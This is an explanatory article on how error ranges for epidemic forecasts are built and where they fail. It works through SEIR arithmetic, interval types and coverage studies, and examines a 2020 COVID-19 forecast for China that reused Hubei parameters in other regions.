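# Error ranges for machine-learning epidemic forecasts fitted to a single region

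## What does the error range on an epidemic forecast claim?

An epidemic forecast estimates how many infections, reported cases, hospital admissions or deaths a place will record over the coming days or weeks. Health agencies use forecasts to allocate beds and staff and to time restrictions. A forecast usually gives a central figure and a range around it, for instance 811 reported cases a day two weeks from now, with a 95% range of 633 to 989. The 95% covers only the kinds of error that the forecaster included in the calculation, and forecasters differ greatly in which kinds they include.

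Epidemic forecasters use tools ranging from short systems of equations to large neural networks. The equations come first here because their quantities appear in nearly all the other tools.

### The SEIR model

A compartmental model sorts a population into disease states and sets the rates at which people move between them. The SEIR model has four states: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed (recovered, dead or isolated). Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, writes it as four equations, with each letter standing for a fraction of the population:

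$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \beta S I - \sigma E \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The term βSI is the flow of new infections. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible, and multiplying by S lowers that number as susceptible people run out. Exposed people become infectious at a daily rate σ, so the mean latent period is 1/σ. Infectious people stop being infectious at a daily rate γ, called the recovery rate, so the mean infectious period is 1/γ. In a fully susceptible population, one case causes β infections a day for an average of 1/γ days, so the average number of people it infects, called the basic reproduction number, is R0 = β/γ.

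Early in an outbreak S is close to 1, and E and I grow together at one exponential rate, r per day. Putting that growth into the two middle equations gives (r + σ)E = βI and (r + γ)I = σE. Multiply the two together, cancel E and I, divide by σγ, and the result is Ma's formula:

$$R_0 = \frac{(r+\sigma)(r+\gamma)}{\sigma\gamma}$$

Forecasters can estimate r from the rising case curve, but not σ or γ directly, so they usually take those from earlier studies, often from another place. The equations also imply that latent and infectious periods follow exponential distributions, which Ma considers unlikely for real diseases. Many working models therefore split the exposed state into several stages.

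### From infections to reported cases

Nobody directly observes the number of exposed (E) or infectious (I) people. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths as noisy proxies for a hidden epidemic, because some infections cause no symptoms, testing is patchy, and reports come in late. A forecasting model therefore needs a second layer that predicts the reported data from the infections.

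That layer has two main quantities. The reported fraction ρ is the share of infections that ever appears in the case counts. The reporting delay is the time between an infection, or the start of symptoms, and its appearance in the data. The layer also includes random scatter. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) uses a typical version for Ebola, in which reported cases in a week follow a negative binomial distribution whose mean is ρ times that week's new infections. The negative binomial is a distribution for counts that allows more scatter than the Poisson, whose variance equals its mean.

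### A worked region

An invented region makes the arithmetic concrete. Its reports arrive on the day of infection, so the delay is zero for now.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Population | 1,000,000 |
| New infections today | 500 |
| Growth rate r | 0.10 per day (doubling in about 7 days) |
| Mean latent period 1/σ | 5 days (σ = 0.2) |
| Mean infectious period 1/γ | 5 days (γ = 0.2) |
| Basic reproduction number R0 | 0.3 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 2.25 |
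| Transmission rate β | 2.25 × 0.2 = 0.45 per day |
| Reported fraction ρ | 0.4 |
| Reported cases today | 500 × 0.4 = 200 |
| Central forecast, day 14 | 200 × e^1.4 ≈ 811 reported cases a day |

The two growth equations give 1,667 people in the exposed state today and 1,111 in the infectious state. As a check, multiplying 1,111 by 0.45 gives the 500 new infections. By day 14 the epidemic will have infected about 20,000 people, or 2% of the region. The forecast of 811 does not account for the falling number of susceptible people, which would lower it by 3 or 4%.

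### Where forecasters keep their regional assumptions

*How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts forecasting models into compartmental models, statistical or machine-learning models, and hybrids of the two. The survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) uses much the same categories. For a forecast fitted to a single region, the important difference between these types is where the region's peculiarities end up.

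In a mechanistic model, the assumptions appear as named parameters. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*, forecast simulated Ebola outbreaks patterned on Liberia's. Their parameter table gives a reported fraction of 70%, taken from a study of an outbreak before 2014, and a reporting delay of one week, with "assumption" listed as its source. Anyone who doubts either number can change it and rerun the model.

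A purely data-driven learner, such as a recurrent network trained on past case counts, has no such table. It maps recent counts to future counts without explicit values for ρ, the delay, σ or γ. These still affect every count in the training data, so the network's weights absorb them. Someone moving the network to a region that reports half as large a share of its infections, and reports them a week later, has no entry to correct. Su and colleagues add that such models can give physically inconsistent forecasts at long horizons (far into the future) or when conditions change.

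Hybrid models contain assumptions in several places. *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* describes two broad designs. One feeds epidemiological quantities such as reproduction numbers into a learner as inputs, so the forecast also depends on the assumptions used to estimate those quantities. The other puts learnable parts inside the equations of an epidemic model, or trains a network to follow those equations.

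A physics-informed neural network follows the second design. Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, trained one to minimise the sum of two penalties, one for missing the training data and one for violating SEIR-type equations with added compartments for deaths. They trained it once, on simulated epidemics, and reused it for every forecast, as *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) had done for flu. Its inputs are time, R0 and the delay in reporting deaths. The latent period (3.7 days) and the infectious period (2.5 days) come from the literature and are constants in the equations, so changing either one requires retraining the network.

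Su and colleagues' own hybrid, EpiNode, lets the rates vary over time but keeps them within limits. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a formula stretches it onto a preset range for the disease, for instance

$$\gamma(t) = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\,\tilde\gamma(t)$$

If a new region's recovery rate lies outside the model's limits, the model cannot output that rate, however much local data it is given. The limits keep the forecasts plausible, but they are an assumption that is easy to overlook because the rates inside them look as though they came from the data.

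### Three intervals with similar names

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as γ or R0. Its percentage describes the method used to build it. If a 95% method were applied to many repeated samples, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. The University of Colorado's *Computational Bayesian Statistics* describes a credible interval as the Bayesian version. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over plausible values, updates it with the data, and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. Anyone who accepts the prior can then say that γ lies in the range with 95% probability. When there are few data, the range can depend mostly on the prior.

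A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the number of cases reported on day 14. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, insists on a separate name for these ranges because a future value is random when the forecast is made, while a parameter is unknown but not random. But Chatfield notes that some writers call prediction intervals confidence intervals, and Funk and colleagues call the ranges on their case forecasts credible intervals, so a reader has to check whether a range is for a parameter or a count.

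Suppose a fit to the worked region's data gives a tight 95% confidence interval for the growth rate, 0.095 to 0.105. Carried forward 14 days, that interval alone gives a range of 756 to 870 reported cases a day. This range is for the expected count, and the actual count will scatter around it.

| What the 95% range includes | Reported cases a day, day 14 |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in r only | 756 to 870 |
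| Uncertainty in r, Poisson scatter | 731 to 891 |
| Uncertainty in r, negative binomial scatter | 633 to 989 |

The last row uses a variance of μ + μ²/100, where μ is the mean. This is the milder of two noise levels that Rama and colleagues added to their simulated weekly counts. Its range is three times as wide as the first row's, although the estimate of r is the same. More data would narrow the first row's range almost to a single value, but the last row's would stay at about 643 to 979 even if the forecaster knew r exactly.

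### Coverage

Coverage is the share of observed outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 90% prediction intervals, about ninety should contain the observed outcome. Coverage can also be measured for confidence intervals, but only in simulations, where the experimenter knows the true parameter.

King and colleagues ran such a simulation, generating 500 artificial outbreaks at each of three noise levels. They fitted a deterministic model, one with no element of chance, to the weekly counts and then to running totals of the same counts. The estimates of R0 were about right on average either way, but with running totals the 99% confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time. Each running total includes all the earlier errors, so the points are not independent, and the smooth curve they form makes the noise look small. Fitting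 to running totals was common practice. A review, *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, found that published intervals for R0 were about 85% narrower when the modellers had used running totals.

Rama and colleagues tested prediction intervals on two simulated epidemics, with R0 of 1.5 and 2.0, forecasting one to four weeks ahead. Their hybrid neural model estimated R0 to within about 1% in both epidemics, with a much narrower range than a conventional stochastic model. But its 90% prediction intervals contained only 55% of outcomes in one epidemic and 32% in the other. They made the forecasts by running the network at many plausible parameter values, so the intervals included only parameter uncertainty (the first row of the table above). The stochastic model also simulated chance in who infects whom, and its 90% intervals contained every outcome.

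A range that contains every outcome is also a failure, though a milder one. Early in the simulated epidemics, the upper limits of the stochastic model's intervals reached four to six times the count that followed. A wide enough range always scores well on coverage, so forecasters also use the weighted interval score, which penalises width as well as misses. A forecast can also have good coverage and still be lopsided. In Funk and colleagues' test, the 95% ranges kept good coverage up to ten weeks ahead, but fewer than 40% of outcomes landed above the central forecast, when half should have. The model had drifted towards predicting too many cases.

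### What can go wrong with the forecast itself

Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in any forecast from a statistical model: random variation in individual outcomes, uncertainty in the estimated parameters, choices about the model's form (such as how many past values to include), doubt whether the model was right for the past, and doubt whether it will stay right. A prediction interval should cover all five but rarely does, while a confidence interval usually covers only the uncertainty in the estimated parameters. For epidemics, these sources fall conveniently into four groups: noise in the counts, uncertain parameters, wrong model structure and changed behaviour.

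Noise in the counts is the best-understood source of error, but forecasters still model it incorrectly. Ma separates observation error, such as unreported cases and typing mistakes, from process error, which is the chance in who infects whom. Observation errors are more or less independent from week to week, but process errors carry over, because an unlucky week leaves more infectious people to start the next one. King and colleagues give this carryover as a reason to distrust deterministic models, whose ranges widen too slowly as the forecast horizon grows.

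The assumed amount of noise matters just as much. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studied the common method of estimating Rt, the reproduction number at a given time, under the Poisson assumption that the variance equals the mean. If the true variance is φ times the mean, the method's standard error is too small by a factor of √φ. A nominal 90% interval should contain the true Rt about 82% of the time at φ = 1.5 and about 50% at φ = 6, and the paper's simulations gave the same figures.

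Parameters are uncertain because the forecaster estimates some from limited data and doesn't estimate others at all. *Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia* held one group of inputs fixed at a time to see how much the forecast range shrank. In an uncontrolled epidemic, fixing the transmission parameters shrank it most, and fixing the parameters for the course of the disease, including how long people stay infectious, also shrank it considerably. Forecasters do the same thing, without announcing it, whenever they fix a parameter at a value from the literature, because the calculation then treats that value as certain. Both of Rama and colleagues' models fixed the latent period at 3.7 days and the infectious period at 2.5 days. This did no harm in their simulated epidemics, because they had generated the data with the same values, but the true values in a real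 region may differ.

A model has the wrong structure when its equations leave out something that matters. Adjusting β, σ and γ may still produce a good fit to past data, but it can't fully correct the error. Chatfield lists uncertainty about the model among the reasons why prediction intervals are too narrow, because the standard formulas treat the best-fitting model as the true one. For example, Su and colleagues trained a physics-informed network on simulated data in which only the infectious fraction was visible. Its forecasts were accurate when recovered people stayed immune, but when immunity wore off, its estimates of the hidden states and the long-run course were wrong.

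Structural error is at least partly detectable. King and colleagues fitted a stochastic SEIR model to the West African Ebola outbreak and compared many simulations from it with the data. In Guinea and Liberia, weekly case counts followed the previous week's counts far more closely in the data than in the simulations. They took this as a warning against treating those outbreaks as simple SEIR epidemics, and suspected that the mismatch arose because transmission was concentrated in shifting local hotspots.

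Changed behaviour is the hardest of the four to include in an error range because it happens after the data end. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* looks back at official modelling for England. Modellers could have foreseen that people would mix more during that summer's European football championship, but not by how much or for how long. Nobody predicted the "pingdemic" of July 2021, when the health service's contact-tracing app told very large numbers of people to isolate. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* found in simulations that, even with a sound model, data from before the first wave could not show how strongly people would react to risk, because people had hardly begun to react.

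Suppose contacts in the worked region fall on the day of the forecast, so that β drops by 10%, from 0.45 to 0.405, and nothing else changes. The SEIR equations then give about 604 reported cases a day on day 14. That is below the widest range in the table, 633 to 989, which allows for uncertainty in r and generous scatter but assumes that β stays constant.

Rama and colleagues forecast weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave with models that contained no information about lockdown or movement. The 90% intervals contained 39% of outcomes for the neural hybrid and 44% for the stochastic model, compared with 79% for a naive forecast that repeated the last known value. Up to the peak, both models overpredicted deaths by a factor of about two at one week ahead and four to seven at three or four weeks. Rama and colleagues attributed the low coverage mainly to forecasts in the wrong place,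 since many of the intervals were already fairly wide. Fitting the hybrid to only the latest five weeks raised its coverage to 62%, as would be expected if the older data no longer reflected conditions in London. But they also changed how the data were weighted, so the improvement may have more than one cause.

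## What happened when a 2020 forecast reused one region's parameters elsewhere?

On 23 January 2020 China quarantined whole cities, restricted travel and closed public spaces to contain COVID-19. Within weeks, *Modified SEIR and AI prediction of the epidemics trend of COVID-19* forecast the size of the epidemic under those controls. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2020) estimated transmission and recovery from ten days of case counts in Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, and used the same values for Guangdong, Zhejiang and the whole of mainland China. They published four 95% ranges for the final number of cases. The official counts at the end of April fell inside two of them.

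The *Journal of Thoracic Disease* accepted the paper on 28 February, one day after submission. Another journal had rejected an earlier version. Staff at the *Journal of Thoracic Disease* reviewed the revision within 24 hours. Two of the paper's authors were that journal's editor-in-chief and executive editor.

### How Yang and colleagues built the SEIR forecast

Yang and colleagues' model has the usual four SEIR states, but exposed people already infect others. σ is therefore the rate at which exposed people develop symptoms, and 1/σ is the incubation period rather than the latent period of a standard SEIR model. They set 1/σ at 7 days, which they called the midpoint of the reported range of 2 to 14 days, although the midpoint is 8. The model also moves people in and out of each province every day, based on an online index of rail, air and road traffic.

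The 2020 forecast split the transmission rate β into k, the number of contacts a person has each day, and b, the probability that a contact passes on the infection. It assumed 15 contacts a day before 23 January, 3 afterwards, and 10 from 1 March. That left b and γ to estimate from data.

The data were Hubei's running totals of confirmed cases, from 45 on 16 January to 1,052 on 25 January. Yang and colleagues fitted them with a simple formula for early growth that starts from one infectious person:

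$$I(t) = e^{(kb-\gamma)t}$$

The forecast included a 9-day gap before the first count, to allow for the time between the first infection and its diagnosis. The fit gave b = 0.05249 (95% confidence interval 0.05068 to 0.05429) and γ = 0.154 (0.0721 to 0.238), which means an average infectious period of 6.5 days (4.2 to 13.9).

The formula used for the fit has no exposed state, although the forecasting model does. It describes the number of people currently infectious but was fitted to running totals, which King and colleagues had shown to produce intervals that are far too narrow. The fit also equated reported cases with infections. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimated that 3.5% of cases in mainland China were detected and reported before 19 January, and 36.6% afterwards. Hubei's ten counts span that date, so some of their growth probably came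 from increased testing, but the formula attributes all of it to transmission.

Yang and colleagues do not state how many contacts a day (k) they used in the fit. If the first count falls on day 10, ten contacts a day gives 41 cases on 16 January and about 1,150 on 25 January, which matches the counts well. Fifteen contacts a day gives 563 and about 168,000. If they fit the transmission probability b at ten contacts, multiplying it by fifteen, as the forecast does for exposed people, makes transmission 50% faster than the Hubei counts support.

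The 2020 forecast reused b, γ, σ and the contact numbers for Guangdong and Zhejiang. Its local inputs were the population, the traffic, and the number of exposed people arriving from Hubei, estimated from case counts in Hubei's cities. These inputs sometimes made little difference. Although Guangdong has twice as many people as Zhejiang, the forecast gave both provinces 10,061 cases if controls came five days late and 453 if they came five days early.

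### The neural network trained on SARS

Yang and colleagues also trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network that carries information forward through a sequence. There was too little COVID-19 data to train one, so they used China's counts from the 2003 outbreak of SARS, which is caused by a related coronavirus. Those counts were available only for April to June. They adjusted the SARS data with COVID-19 values for transmission, incubation, recovery and contacts.

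The network predicted each day's new cases from the previous three days' counts. Three months of daily counts yield fewer than 90 such examples, so the researchers kept the network small, with one LSTM layer of 25 units, and trained it for 500 passes through the data. They then gave it China's daily COVID-19 counts from 22 January to 7 February and had it forecast the next 80 days. From the fourth day of the forecast, all the inputs to a network of this kind are its own earlier predictions.

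The model forecast 95,811 cases by the end of April, with no error range. Yang and colleagues called its match to the reported daily cases from 22 January to 10 February "remarkable", but 17 of those 20 days were in the data they had given it. Its predicted peak, on 4 February, was also in that period.

The paper presented the network as corroboration of the SEIR model, but the two forecasts were not independent because the COVID-19 parameters had shaped the network's training data. The abstract goes further, saying the network corroborated a predicted second peak in Hubei if the quarantine ended. The network's only input was national case counts, so it could not represent a change in Hubei's quarantine.

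### The official counts at the end of April

| Forecast | Central figure | Published 95% range | Official count | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, SEIR | 122,122 | 89,741 to 156,794 | 82,874 | No, below |
| Mainland China, LSTM | 95,811 | none | 82,874 | no range given |
| Hubei, SEIR | 59,578 | 39,189 to 66,591 | 68,128 | No, above |
| Guangdong, SEIR | 1,511 | 1,097 to 1,948 | 1,571 to 1,590 | Yes |
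| Zhejiang, SEIR | 1,491 | 1,066 to 1,851 | about 1,268 | Yes |

The mainland and Hubei counts run to midnight on 30 April and come from the National Health Commission's *May 1* briefing (2020). WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 30 April has a higher total for China, 84,373, because it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Guangdong had 1,571 cases on 15 April, according to a provincial notice carried by the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2020), and 1,590 on 19 May, according to *Kindergartens and training centres to reopen from June 2nd* (2020), so its end-of-April total was between the two. Zhejiang had 1,218 local and 50 imported cases up to 7 May, according to the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang to enhance efforts to control imported COVID-19 cases* (2020). The model did not include arrivals from abroad, but removing imported cases from the counts does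 not change any of the four results.

The national forecast was 47% too high, and the excess was outside Hubei, Guangdong and Zhejiang. Those provinces had 80% of the country's cases on 10 February, but their central forecasts add up to 62,580, only 51% of the national forecast. The remaining 59,542 cases would have had to come from the other 28 provincial-level regions, which reported about 11,900. Yang and colleagues ran the national forecast separately, using growth estimated in Hubei, but most of China never had an outbreak like Hubei's.

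The successful forecasts for Guangdong and Zhejiang were easier than they look. By 10 February Guangdong had already reported 1,177 cases, about three-quarters of its total at the end of April, and Zhejiang had reported 1,117, nearly nine-tenths of its total. The lower limits of both forecast ranges were below these counts, and a running total does not normally fall, so the bottom of each range was already almost impossible. For Zhejiang, assuming no further cases would have given a total 12% too low, while the model's central figure was 18% too high. For Guangdong, the model's error was 4 or 5%, compared with about 25% for assuming no further cases.

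### The change of case definition on 12 February

Hubei's count was above its range partly because the province changed what it counted. Until 12 February, a confirmed case needed a positive PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. That day, Hubei began to accept diagnoses based on lung scans, blood counts and known contacts, which added 16,000 cases overnight, according to Yang and colleagues. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* gives a total of 19,198 cases reported in China on 12 and 13 February. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* compared the seven editions of the national diagnostic criteria issued up to the end of March 2020 and found that only this change caused an abrupt jump in the counts.

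Yang and colleagues stated that their Hubei forecast assumed PCR confirmation, so the official total is not quite the quantity they forecast. Nobody knows how many of the 16,000 added patients would have tested positive later, but the official total was only 1,537 cases above the forecast range. If a tenth of the added patients would never have tested positive, the PCR-only total falls inside the range. The same correction increases the national forecast's error, because the national count was already below the range.

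According to *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, earlier studies usually avoided the problem by ending their data before 13 February. The paper's own model runs past that date, with one reporting parameter set by hand for Wuhan, Hubei's capital, on that day only. That works for fitting past data, but a forecaster in early February could not have known that the definition would change, and a range built from uncertainty in b and γ does not account for the change.

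### How much the interval for γ matters

The early-growth formula shows how much uncertainty the fit left. If b stays at 0.05249 and γ moves to one end of its interval, the forecast for day t changes by a factor of e^(Δγ × t), where Δγ is the change in γ, regardless of k. Over 14 days, the lower end of the interval, 0.0721, multiplies the forecast by e^(0.0819 × 14), or 3.1, and the upper end, 0.238, divides it by 3.2, so the two resulting forecasts differ tenfold. The interval for b matters much less. At ten contacts a day, its upper end raises the forecast by about 29% and its lower end cuts it by about 22%.

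This calculation overstates the uncertainty while conditions stay the same. The Hubei counts show only how fast cases grew, which is the difference kb − γ. If the true γ is higher than the estimate, a fit to the same counts makes up for it with a higher b, and the two errors cancel in the forecast. Yang and colleagues' separate intervals do not show this link. At ten contacts a day, a γ of 0.238 needs a b of 0.0609 to match the counts, which is well outside the published interval for b. (Whether case counts can ever separate the two is a larger problem, known as identifiability.)

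The cancellation depends on k staying the same, but the forecast cut k from 15 to 3 contacts a day on 23 January. The table lists three pairs of b and γ that all give the central fit's growth at ten contacts a day, and shows what the formula gives for each pair at three contacts a day.

| γ | Infectious period | b that matches the Hubei counts | Change in infections over 14 days at 3 contacts a day |
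|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0721 | 13.9 days | 0.0443 | 2.3 times as many |
| 0.154 | 6.5 days | 0.0525 | about level |
| 0.238 | 4.2 days | 0.0609 | fewer than half |

Three descriptions of January that fit equally well therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the controls would work. Yang and colleagues' four published ranges are much narrower than this spread, with upper limits only 1.7 to 1.8 times the lower ones. They derived the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, but did not list the inputs they varied. The comparison is inexact because the growth formula only roughly describes a whole epidemic, but it suggests that the ranges left out much of the uncertainty about recovery.

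With the central values and three contacts a day, kb is 0.157, slightly above γ, so infections would hold level even if exposed people infected nobody. Yet Yang and colleagues' published curves fall towards zero by late April. Their printed equations also multiply by contacts twice, once inside β and once separately, which would make the epidemic grow faster still. Something else in the calculation must have brought the curves down, but the published parameters don't show what it was.

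### The authors' own caveats

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their incubation period was probably too long. By the time they wrote the paper, a study of Chinese patients had found a median of three days. When they reran the model with shorter periods, the epidemic peaked earlier and ended smaller. This makes sense because exposed people in their model have five times as many contacts as people with symptoms, so a shorter stay in the exposed state removes many infections. They suggested that the long incubation period might explain why the SEIR peak came later than the network's. A shorter period would have moved the national forecast towards the official count but also lowered the Hubei forecast, which was already too low.

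The researchers also noted that the SARS data seemed too few for long-term prediction and that the model ignored seasons and changes in testing capacity. They expected that more testing in Wuhan could prolong the peak or produce a second one, and they wrote that counts based on PCR alone probably understated the epidemic. They did not widen the published ranges to account for any of these limits.

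### What the forecast got right

Yang and colleagues got the general shape right, forecasting one wave that would peak in February under the existing controls and fade by the end of April, though it faded sooner. WHO's situation report for 9 March shows that China was reporting 45 new cases a day by then, and Hubei added only 385 more by the end of April. Earlier modellers had expected other Chinese cities to follow Wuhan despite its quarantine, and Yang and colleagues were right to reject that. Their network's figure was 16% too high, which is good for an 80-day forecast, but a single figure from a network trained on another disease is weak evidence that the method works.

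Other forecasts of the same epidemic show that a forecast can have an accurate central figure and a poor range, or the reverse. *Transmission patterns of COVID-19 in the mainland of China*, which used data up to 17 February, put the total on 2 May at 86,763, less than 5% too high. But its 95% range, 86,067 to 87,460, was so narrow that even the lower end was more than 3,000 cases too high. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* used data only up to 4 February and had a much worse central figure, 58,415, but its range of 42,516 to 133,083 contained the outcome. This second forecast had an easier test in one respect, because the count for 10 May was already known when the paper was published, whereas Yang and colleagues were forecasting live.

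Yang and colleagues most emphasized their conclusion that introducing controls five days later would have tripled the epidemic, to 351,874 cases. They gave no range for that figure, and it cannot be checked against any official count. It depends on how fast infections grew at 15 contacts a day, a contact number that does not reproduce the Hubei counts.

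## How much do the recovery rate and the exposed-to-infectious rate change a forecast?

The recovery rate γ and the exposed-to-infectious rate σ barely affect a two-week forecast if the forecaster borrows them from another place but fits the transmission rate β to local case counts. They still heavily affect the reproduction number and the eventual size of the epidemic. If the forecaster borrows β as well, as Yang and colleagues did for Guangdong and Zhejiang, an error of two days in the latent or infectious period can change the two-week forecast by about half.

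### The growth rate in terms of β, σ and γ

Ma's formula for R0 comes from multiplying the two early-growth equations together, which gives

$$(r+\sigma)(r+\gamma) = \beta\sigma$$

This is a quadratic equation in r, and its larger root is the early growth rate:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sqrt{(\sigma-\gamma)^2 + 4\beta\sigma} - (\sigma+\gamma)\right]$$

For the region in the worked example (β = 0.45, σ = γ = 0.2), the square root is 0.6 and r is 0.10, as expected.

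Ma's formula also has a tidier form, in which each period appears once:

$$R_0 = \left(1+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\left(1+\frac{r}{\gamma}\right)$$

Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, reach this form by a more general route. The generation interval is the time between one person's infection and the infection of someone they infect. In an epidemic growing at rate r, the number of people infected a days ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ra). If each case infects R people, spread over time according to a distribution g(a), then adding up the contributions of all past cases must give today's new infections. Today's number cancels, leaving

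$$\frac{1}{R} = \int_0^\infty e^{-ra} g(a)\, da$$

The SEIR model implies a particular distribution g(a), with a mean of 1/σ + 1/γ, and putting it into the integral gives the product formula. Other models imply other distributions. Converting a growth rate into a reproduction number, or back, requires assuming a distribution.

### When the forecaster fits β to local cases

Forecasters can estimate the growth rate r from local case counts without knowing σ or γ. The New Zealand forecasting system described in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) calculates r as the daily change in the logarithm of modelled cases, and needs an assumed generation interval only to calculate reproduction numbers. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* draws the same distinction between growth rates and reproduction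 numbers in general.

The table below shows the SEIR model fitted to the example region's growth rate of 0.10 per day, using three different pairs of latent and infectious periods.

| Latent period | Infectious period | β from the fit | R0 | Reported cases a day, day 14 | Cut in transmission that stops growth | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 days | 0.39 | 1.95 | 811 | 49% | 78% |
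| 5 days | 5 days | 0.45 | 2.25 | 811 | 56% | 85% |
| 7 days | 10 days | 0.34 | 3.40 | 811 | 71% | 96% |

The forecasts nearly match because the fit adjusts β until the growth rate is right, whatever periods are assumed. The number of susceptible people falls at slightly different speeds in the three cases, but this makes the forecasts differ by less than 2% by day 14.

The last two columns do depend on the periods. The final size is the share of the population that the epidemic eventually infects if nothing interrupts it. Dividing the SEIR equation for susceptible people by the equation for removed people shows that the logarithm of S falls by R0 for every unit increase in the removed fraction. At the end of the epidemic everyone who caught the disease is in the removed state, so the final size z satisfies

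$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

In a region of a million people, the gap between the first and last rows is about 180,000 infections. The rows also imply different effects of control measures, as the three fits to Hubei's counts did. If people halved their contacts, the reproduction number would fall to 0.98, 1.13 or 1.70, depending on the row. Infections would then slowly decline, grow by about 1% a day, or grow by almost 4% a day. Refitting therefore protects the forecast against errors in σ and γ only while conditions stay as they were during the fit.

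The same pattern appears with real data. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, fitted models to daily cases from a flu outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. Models with and without an exposed state produced similar curves, but R0 was 35.9 with the exposed state and 3.74 without it. Wearing and colleagues attributed the size of the gap partly to the small population.

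When the assumed generation interval is wrong, the conclusions that still hold tend to be about whether infections are rising or falling. Dagpunar, in a contribution to a Royal Statistical Society discussion of the reproduction number, estimated Rt for the Alpha and Delta variants of COVID-19 on 15 May 2021 under six different generation intervals. Rt was below 1 for Alpha and above 1 for Delta under all six. But Delta's estimated transmissibility advantage was 43% with a mean interval of 3.0 days and 115% with a mean of 6.8 days.

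Funk and colleagues refitted β in their Ebola forecasts, letting it drift over time to follow the counts. Where the simulated patient records gave no dates, they took an incubation period of 6 days and an infectious period of 7.8 days from the study of a pre-2014 outbreak. They considered the model better suited to short-term forecasts than to predicting the peak or the final size, and attributed this to its simple structure. The table above gives another reason to expect the same of any model that takes these periods from a different outbreak.

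### When β comes from another region

A region with few cases may have no usable growth rate of its own, so a forecaster has to calculate one from β, σ and γ values taken from elsewhere, with no local counts to correct it. Each forecast below starts from the example region's 200 reported cases and applies the new growth rate immediately.

| Assumptions | r per day | R0 | Reported cases a day, day 14 | Change |
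|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.45, both periods 5 days | 0.100 | 2.25 | 811 | |
| β = 0.45, infectious period 7 days | 0.130 | 3.15 | 1,233 | +52% |
| β = 0.45, latent period 3 days | 0.126 | 2.25 | 1,173 | +45% |
| R0 = 2.25, infectious period 7 days | 0.084 | 2.25 | 646 | −20% |

For the second row, γ is 1/7, or 0.143. The growth formula gives

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sqrt{(0.2-0.143)^2 + 0.36} - 0.343\right] = 0.130$$

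After two weeks, the forecast changes by a factor of e^(14 × 0.0299), or 1.52. The same error adds 23% after one week and 87% after three, as long as most people are still susceptible.

A longer infectious period raises the forecast because each case keeps infecting people for longer. With a shorter latent period, each case still infects 2.25 people but does so sooner, so R0 does not reflect the change. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025) shows more generally, using simulations, that generation times do not affect whether infections eventually grow or decline but do affect how fast this happens in calendar time.

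The last row of the table shows that the effect of a two-day error in the infectious period depends on whether the forecaster imports β or R0. If β is fixed, a longer infectious period means more infections per case, and the error raises the forecast by half. If R0 is fixed, the same number of infections is spread over more days, so growth slows and the forecast falls by a fifth.

*Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* (Park, Bolker and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where an imported R0 would have misled. An estimate of about 3.8 for COVID-19 in eleven European countries looked broadly consistent with earlier estimates from China. But it assumed a mean generation interval of 6.5 days, whereas Park and colleagues obtained 8.5 days by pooling seven early studies of Wuhan. With the shorter interval, an R0 of 3.8 requires growth of 0.27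 a day, while the Wuhan studies suggested 0.17. After 14 days, the higher growth rate would produce about four times as many cases as the lower one.

The forecast range should therefore include uncertainty in a borrowed period. If the forecaster knows only that the infectious period is between 4 and 7 days, and holds β at 0.45, the forecast for day 14 runs from 580 to 1,233 reported cases a day. This is wider than the range of 633 to 989 that allowed for an uncertain growth rate and generous scatter, even though it includes no scatter.

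### How epidemiologists estimate the two periods

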